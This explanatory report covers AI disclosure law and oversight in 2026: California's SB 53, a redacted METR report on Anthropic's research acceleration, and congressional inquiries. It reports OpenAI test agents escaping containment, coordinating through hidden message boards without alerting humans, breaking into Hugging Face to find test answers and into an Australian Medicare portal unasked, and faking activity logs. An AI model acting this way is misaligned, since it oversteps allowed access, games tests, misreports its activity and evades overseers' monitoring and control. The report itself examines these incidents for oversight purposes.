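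An example with invented numbers shows why both camps can support disclosure laws. Suppose a strict rule would cost $2 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if some danger is real, which legislators think is 10% likely. The rule's expected benefit is $1 billion, so it isn't worth adopting yet. Now suppose a disclosure law would reveal a real danger 80% of the time, early enough to act. Legislators could then adopt the strict rule in those cases, for a net gain of $8 billion. Ignoring false alarms, the disclosure law is worth 10% × 80% × $8 billion, or $640 million. If developers hid half of the results that the law would otherwise have revealed, it would still be worth $320 million, probably far more than the reports cost to write.

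Better reporting doesn't help with a danger that gives no early signs. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. The evidence looked good until then, and better reporting of the successful launches would have made the shuttle seem even safer.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full text. The strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. By signing, Newsom accepted the focus on the largest models that he had criticised a year earlier, although the statute requires a state department to review the definitions every year.

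The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Legislators thus wrote into law the comparison with a search engine that sceptics of the bioweapons demonstrations had asked for.

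Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits these risks, and must then follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the statute excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A California Assembly analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures.

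A developer may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, so readers should at least know when something is missing. It must also keep the redacted text for five years.

Other information goes to the state in confidence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot get these summaries or the incident reports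 through a records request. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents.

The statute also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company, but this does not cover reports to journalists. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported criticism that late amendments had narrowed the group of protected employees. An engineer who comes across a danger outside their own job has to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law.

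### Removing a dangerous result

Suppose a developer finds, just before it releases a model, that beginners plan a biological attack three times as well with the model as with a search engine. It then takes this result out of its public report. How much anyone else can learn depends on how it does so:

| What the developer does | What the public learns | What the state learns | What a court could learn |
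|---|---|---|---|
| Blacks out the result and gives a reason | Something is missing, and roughly why | The same as the public | The full result, and whether the redaction was necessary |
| Leaves the result out of the summary without a mark | Nothing | Nothing, unless an employee reports it | Whatever the company's remaining records show |
| Writes that its tests found no serious danger | Something false | Something false, unless an employee reports it | Whether the statement was misleading, if the records survive |

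The state learns no more than the public here because the confidential summaries cover only the developer's internal use of its models, and this test was about what customers might do. If the test had shown the model sabotaging the developer's own research, the state should have received a summary. The statute also gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand redacted text.

Omitting the result without marking the omission may well be illegal, since the report has to summarise the developer's assessment results. But the statute doesn't define how full the summary must be, and the developer could argue that one test among hundreds did not need a mention. The duty to keep the missing text for five years applies only to redactions, so unmarked omissions are harder to catch.

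Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and would first need a reason to suspect a violation. A marked redaction gives little reason for suspicion, because outsiders can't tell a proper redaction from an improper one. A tip from the person who ran the test would be more useful, and that person's job would probably qualify them for whistleblower protection. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the strictest duties.

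The European Union relies more on confidential reporting. Developers that sign the code of practice accompanying its AI Act send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed risk report on each of their most capable models, and publish a summary if the risks make it necessary. The act itself requires developers of such models to report serious incidents to the office, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. In the example above, the AI Office should receive the dangerous result even if the public does not see it. Europeans would then have to trust the office to act on it, as the British public has to trust AISI.

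### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first prominent accusation under it came in February. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model with high hacking ability without the safeguards against deception and sabotage that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI disputed this. The watchdog could make the accusation without a leak because OpenAI had published the framework.

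The incident reports were less useful. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public heard about the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

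Three of the four kinds of critical incident in the statute involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, so Snow understandably ruled those out. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. In late August, after Snow had spoken, METR reported that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill rather than one designed to provoke deception, so one could argue that OpenAI owed the state a report. The office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

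Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The secrecy rules partly explain why she couldn't tell. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature but does not have to, and its first combined report was not due until 2027.

Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and was running for Congress, said the bill would have covered the attack. He had an interest in saying so, but its mandatory audits would at least have brought an outside auditor into the company whether or not OpenAI agreed. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they had no regrets, and Khanna argued that regulation should be federal.

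OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The request went partly against its interest, though stricter rules would apply to its competitors too.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, got further with older laws. He opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued the company in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws on its cover page, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies.

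The complaint also discloses that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the Office of Emergency Services was right about the threshold, SB 53 may have required OpenAI to report few or none of these incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

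*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September. Neither of the two audit laws requires a developer to undergo an audit, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). One sets up a voluntary system of approved auditors, and the other creates a register of auditors from 2029. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by mid-November what to do about mandatory independent checks, kill switches and wider incident reporting. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that included provisions for audits and a kill switch.

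In November *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) called SB 53 a critical first step, but concluded that California still had to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Its writers' criticism is more persuasive than their praise because several of them had worked on the 2025 report that inspired the law.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and a federal law could override all of them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Congress rejected one proposed ban on state AI regulation in 2025 (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). That November, 36 state attorneys general wrote to oppose another attempt, in the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's *Attorney General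 Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Moses notes that a Justice Department task force now targets California's AI laws, among others. By September 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, so if SB 53 had been struck down, no general federal duty to disclose would have replaced it.

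## The redacted METR report and the British Parliament

Britain has no law like California's SB 53. So when a committee of MPs wanted the evidence behind METR's November 2026 report on the speed of research at Anthropic, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had to write to the company and ask for it.

### Why the pace of research matters

The risk of faster AI research is that dangerous abilities will arrive sooner, while the people who test models, design safeguards and write laws work no faster. Suppose testers need four months to find out whether a new model is dangerous and put safeguards in place. If developers take a year to reach the next level of ability, the testers finish with eight months to spare. If developers take only three months, the next model arrives before the testers have finished with the last one.

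AI progress could also speed itself up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. If it did, people would have fewer chances to notice a system acting against its makers' wishes, and a flawed system could pass its flaws on to its successor.

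AI can speed up safety research too, so safeguards won't necessarily fall behind. But AI is most clearly useful for tasks whose results someone can grade, and safety is hard to grade. As Cotra points out, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

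*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected. Its evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models, which matter because a model can be helping with research inside a company long before the public hears of it. But the evaluators did not ask to try those models themselves, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests, so they relied on Anthropic's records and on what its employees told them.

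METR alone decided on the methods and conclusions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic received the full report on 22 October, two weeks before publication.

Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public for the first time. A finding of rapid progress might please investors but alarm regulators, so it is hard to say which result would have suited the company better.

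### How much faster

METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

| Question | METR's estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks? | About 2 times the earlier rate | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
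| How fast have its index scores risen since October 2025? | 1.9 times the earlier rate | 1.5 to 2.8 in the main analysis, 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses |
| What if the calculation includes other developers' models? | 1.4 times the earlier rate | METR offered two explanations for the lower figure |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80% | Substantial, since this is a subjective estimate |

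At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The range of 1.5 to 2.8 around that figure covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, and thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. These assumptions widen the range, and at its low end, 1.1, progress would hardly have accelerated.

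The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the later rise. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Outsiders can run similar calculations on released models, but they have no scores for the unreleased ones.

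So the test scores alone are consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to a large one. METR settled on about two partly because of other evidence, some of which the public cannot see. Even with that evidence, its team was not unanimous.

The cause of the faster progress is harder to establish than the speed itself. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its computing power faster than before. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they now tried far more. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

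In informal polls, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A speedup that large for individuals can fit with a much smaller one for the company as a whole. If a project spends half its time on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half waiting for training runs that AI does not shorten, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast.

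### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid, but METR stated that the table, or a note in the text, covers every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore see which conclusions rest partly on redacted evidence.

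The missing material included signs of progress in algorithms, detailed analysis of what might hold development back, and projections of how future models would perform, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*. The last two bear on whether the acceleration will continue. METR reported that it had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), considered this one of the report's most important conclusions and wrote that the report had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Those people could at least partly check METR's figures on the past, but they had to take its word for much of the reasoning about the future.

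METR acknowledged this problem, writing that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure what to make of it. The redactions therefore probably don't hide a single decisive chart. But ambiguous evidence makes an attestation less valuable, because another careful expert who saw the same material might reach a different conclusion, as the bird flu advisers did in 2012 even though they had every document.

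METR's reports are not always so heavily redacted. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies withheld nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. That study concerned the risk that AI agents inside the companies would escape control. Evidence about how agents misbehave presumably helps a competitor less than evidence about how to do research faster, so the heavier redactions in November may be due to the subject rather than to Anthropic becoming more secretive.

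### Two versions of the August risk report

A second METR report, published the same day, gives a rare view of what a redaction can change. It reviews part of Anthropic's 14 August risk report, which covers models in use up to 15 July. METR had read both the public and private versions of the risk report.

In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other faults, METR found that the report drew on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to be much evidence about risk. By August, Anthropic's models were scoring too high on its best research tests for the tests to measure further progress, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This made estimates of how much faster research was going more important.

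In the public version, Anthropic reported that its research had sped up significantly thanks to AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private text that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

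The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate of 1.97, which is less than 2. But a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3, and would not have guessed that Anthropic thought the true figure might be above 2. If Anthropic considered its estimate more likely too high than too low, it must have put the chance of exceeding 2 below one half, though it evidently did not think the chance was negligible.

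The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about that point. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause rather than something like extra computing power.

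This doubling is easy to confuse with the one in the August report, which compared research with AI to research without it. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. By the August report's measure, AI would then make research only about 1.7 times as fast. An official who hears "a factor of two" should ask which rate is the baseline.

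METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. From the private wording, the public would have learned that Anthropic might already have reached a point its own policy treats as a warning, not that its models were about to cause a disaster.

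Later events made the redacted words look more important. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public one that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, the company stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. People who had read only the public report in August had nearly three months less warning that the threshold was close.

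The missing sentence seems unlikely to have helped a competitor. Learning that Anthropic might be working slightly more than twice as fast, instead of slightly less, would not show a competitor how to do the same. The data behind the 1.97 figure might be more useful to a rival, but Anthropic could have removed the data and left the sentence in.

The August report did, however, include unflattering information. In it Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It also admitted a long failure in its safeguards, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If Anthropic had been removing everything unflattering, it would have started with that admission. The omission about the factor of two looks more like Anthropic chose the most comfortable accurate wording, which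 is harder for an outsider to detect than a blacked-out passage.

### The letters

Byrne chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which opened an inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance on 30 September 2026. Two weeks later it questioned senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of any legal power to access models and of independent checks on companies' safety claims. The committee also warned that AISI's reliance on voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

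The committee had also struggled to arrange a meeting with AISI. On 7 September Byrne (2026) complained to its director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had not confirmed a meeting request for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date in the parliamentary recess, when members would be away. MPs could not count on getting an informed opinion on AI research quickly, even from the British government's own experts.

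On 27 November Byrne wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland. By Faisal's account, he asked for the unredacted METR report, or for the missing material in some other form, and for the basis of each redaction. He gave the company a week.

White (2026) replied on the day of the deadline that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the omitted material, because the redacted information was confidential, "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

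White gave this one explanation for all the redactions, although Byrne had asked about each one. The letter does not mention any risk that the material could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. It ends with a paragraph about how much Anthropic values its partnership with the British government and AISI. Semafor reported that, three months earlier, the company had declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing.

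Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a copy in confidence. He argued that his committee must have access to evidence that lets it judge the risks to the country and its constituents, and that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He did not repeat his request for an explanation of each redaction. Anthropic has until 11 December to answer.

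### Competition as a reason to refuse Parliament

Anthropic has a reasonable case against publishing the material, because evidence of a dangerous race could speed up the race. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

The case against showing the redacted material to a committee in confidence is much weaker. The committee's 11 members do not train AI models, so they could speed up a competitor only if the material leaked. Anthropic had already accepted that kind of risk when it let METR's staff see the evidence. MPs may be a bigger risk, since they regularly talk to journalists, while METR routinely handles companies' secrets. Anthropic had also just listed its shares, and might not want a group of legislators to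 know things about its prospects that investors did not. White raised neither point and did not explain why a confidential copy would be unsafe.

A leaked research method would also do less lasting harm than a leaked weapons recipe. It would reduce Anthropic's lead and perhaps bring other developers' models forward by some months. That could still be dangerous if progress is already too fast, but a company can more safely share this sort of secret with a few outsiders.

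Byrne's accusation that companies put competition before safety goes further than the evidence, because a developer that cared only about safety might also hide this material from competitors. But such a developer would have good reason to show the material to legislators in confidence, because they are among the few people who could act on it. Anthropic's refusal to give it to the committee in any form therefore fits a commercial motive somewhat better than a safety motive, unless the company expects MPs to leak it.

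The refusal is also in tension with what Anthropic wants from legislators. In the same letter, White pointed out that Dario Amodei had just proposed principles for AI safety laws, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. To set such a limit, legislators need some way to judge how fast recursive self-improvement is progressing and what might slow it down, and the redacted passages cover both.

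The full report would not settle everything for MPs. McCandlish, who could presumably see all the evidence, wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. MPs are unlikely to resolve a question on which the researchers could not agree. They may not need to, at least on the speed of recent progress, because METR and Anthropic both accept a figure of around two. A committee that only wanted to decide whether the subject deserved attention could act on the public report.

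The hidden evidence matters more for an expensive decision that depends on the future, such as whether Britain should press for a binding limit before the next generation of models. If progress is about to hit a bottleneck, waiting a year might do little harm, but if there is no bottleneck ahead, that year could bring more than two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The public report gives METR's conclusion on this but little of the analysis behind it. The projections and the analysis of constraints would therefore be more useful to the committee than, for example, the details of Anthropic's algorithms, which are probably what a competitor would value most.

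Cotra's general argument about evaluators supports Byrne here. A company's shareholders can rely on an auditor's short verdict because accountants have agreed on rules for what counts as revenue. There are no such rules for deciding how far AI has accelerated research, or how long the acceleration will last, so a verdict without the evidence depends much more on the evaluator's judgement.

Anthropic could have answered at least one of Byrne's original requests without revealing any secrets. In February it had explained each redaction in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR had checked the explanations. Similar explanations for the November report would have shown the committee which passages Anthropic considered commercially valuable and which it considered dangerous, and the committee could have asked METR whether it agreed.

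## Published incidents and anonymous warnings before Congress in 2026

Byrne could ask Anthropic for particular evidence because METR had disclosed that it existed. Members of the US Congress also had something specific to ask about when they questioned OpenAI in the summer of 2026, because its AI agents had broken into another company's systems and that company had announced the break-in. In September they also heard from AI researchers who feared that the technology could kill everyone, but those researchers offered mostly their own judgement, which is harder to question.

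### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into its systems, and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with their guardrails lowered, and they had gone into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers, which the company might have had.

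The incident was much larger than OpenAI's first disclosures suggested. According to a letter from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, reports published in August showed that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board and some 700 had joined the attack (Casar, 2026). None of them alerted a human. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives OpenAI's own timeline, in which an internal team noticed the message board in late May but did not understand what it meant. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July and did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July.

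OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine some of the agents' records under conditions it set. Casar complained that the investigators had six days of supervised access and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards of May. Senator Richard Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, wrote that they had data on a single week (Blumenthal (2026)). Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The site was public, so the researchers did not need the company's permission.

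### What legislators asked OpenAI

The first request was a letter of 31 July in which Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) released the letter. On 10 August, 29 House Democrats sent 23 further questions, which the Office of Representative Casar (2026) published. They asked for the logs, and asked when the agents had reached the internet, how OpenAI had rated the models' dangers beforehand, and whether anyone had disconnected the monitoring during earlier tests.

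OpenAI replied on 31 August, pointing to a conference presentation, its own published account and the reports of outside investigators. Casar called this "insufficient" and listed nine matters it left open. One was how often OpenAI's models had accessed the internet without permission. OpenAI mentioned earlier activity in May and June in a footnote to its reply, but gave no number.

OpenAI later reported more than 80 losses of control to California's attorney general. That may not be quite the count Casar wanted, but it suggests that the company could have given Congress at least a rough figure.

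TIME quoted an unnamed OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Blumenthal repeated the quote in one of the seven questions he sent on 9 September and asked for a list of every such incident. If OpenAI produced the list, nobody would need to know who the employee was or whether to trust them.

News broke the next day of a Senate investigation led by Josh Hawley, a Republican. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Hawley sent 16 questions, called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that its report had "redacted many important details". Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. According to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, answered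 both senators by pointing to the company's "extensive investigation" and detailed report. Hawley, however, was asking about the parts that OpenAI had removed from that report.

The questions also came up in Britain, where Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

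OpenAI paused one kind of training on its frontier models until it had improved security, and promised to monitor its models' written reasoning more widely. The pause is better evidence of concern than the company's statements, because OpenAI lost time against its competitors by pausing.

### The Medicare data portal

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website on 19 June. Somebody at OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. When it could not get some data from one public body, it went to a portal of statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and took both public and non-public data.

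*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and text messages, later tabled in the Australian parliament, that show how slowly news of the break-in travelled. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing past test and training runs. It told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff noticed the email a day later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it, so OpenAI was responsible for most but not all of the delay.

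The government independently confirmed the security flaw. It was less sure what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, according to Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive" but said he was worried that the agent had broken in without being asked (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached!* that the incident might also have affected three other government systems.

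Although Prime Minister Anthony Albanese thought the direct consequences of the breach were minor, his government announced plans in November for an AI safety regulator that could penalise developers for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The rules would apply to every frontier developer that wanted to operate in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider new criminal offences.

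The Australian government did not publish the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Marles nevertheless told reporters that the review showed Australia's cybersecurity agencies to be "among the best in the world", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The public could not check his claim against the text, and the agencies had not noticed the break-in until OpenAI told them.

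### Named insiders

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and posted a warning on X. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. He added that this was not a marketing stunt and that senior people expressed more fear in private than to the press.

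Two of his former colleagues backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.) He believed the company was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote that AI developers thought their technology could cause human extinction. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three.

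Hubinger and Marks were well placed to confirm Coxon's claim about what AI researchers believe. Coxon also had less reason than most insiders to exaggerate, which largely answers the suspicion that he was advertising for Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

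The warning alone does not show that the researchers are right, and none of them published a test result or an internal document with it. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate for an event that has never happened, so he has no track record of predicting such events to examine. The three had also worked at the same company and presumably knew much of the same evidence, so a legislator should not treat their views as three independent judgments.

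Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more useful to a legislator than his percentage, because the remark was against his employer's interest and Anthropic could refute it by publishing a plan.

The percentage was what spread, and the number of researchers credited with it grew. Hawley wrote to OpenAI that three Anthropic researchers had put the risk above 10%, but in the posts that Axios quoted, only Hubinger gave a figure.

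### Private briefings and unnamed employees

On 21 July, the day OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, announced that chief executive Sam Altman planned to brief the Trump administration and members of Congress later that month on the company's next models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) reports that Lehane expected the meetings to cover what the new models could do, particularly at work. He described the agenda but gave no evidence, and legislators outside the meetings could not tell from his description whether Altman would discuss the agents' behaviour.

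In August, Casar's group asked whether the models Altman was previewing belonged to the same family as those that had attacked Hugging Face. Anyone in the room with Altman could have asked him this directly.

Unnamed employees gave a more alarming account. In August a source told Axios that there was "a lot of real concern internally" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that both companies had found such models hard to contain or control in tests. Some of the employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

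They had good reason to stay anonymous, since even California's whistleblower protections do not cover talking to journalists. But "many" could be a small share of employees. In a hypothetical workforce of 4,000, a reporter could find 200 people with this view even if only 5% held it. The claim about the tests matters more because it describes something that happened, and a legislator could ask which tests the models failed and how often.

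OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither reply settles whether the models were hard to control. Anthropic had already disclosed in August that its staff heavily used "Model 2", a model it had no plans to release. But it described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions, and as a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026)). The disclosure confirms that such models exist but does not show that they are dangerous.

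The evidence that reached legislators, or the press they read, differed mainly in how much of it anyone else could check:

| Evidence | What outsiders could check | What they had to take on trust | Who was unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | The victim's own account and the posts on a public website | Much of what the agents did, because OpenAI kept the logs | The OpenAI employee quoted by TIME |
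| Medicare breach | The tabled emails, and the flaw, which officials confirmed | OpenAI's account of what the agent did | Nobody |
| Coxon, Hubinger and Marks | Their names and jobs, and Coxon's resignation | Their judgement of the risk | Nobody |
| Altman's July briefings | The agenda OpenAI announced | Whatever Altman told his audience | The legislators he planned to meet |
| Axios report of 24 November | The existence of some unreleased models | That the strongest ones were hard to control | The employees |

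### Alarm without a bill

Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action that week. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes widely differing proposals. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar were preparing a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while Ted Lieu, a Democrat, was promoting a bipartisan bill to require a kill switch. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted caution because "we need AI to flourish".

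Some legislators were unmoved. A senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same Democrat supported creating a special committee on AI, partly because their own staff would then not have to learn about the subject.

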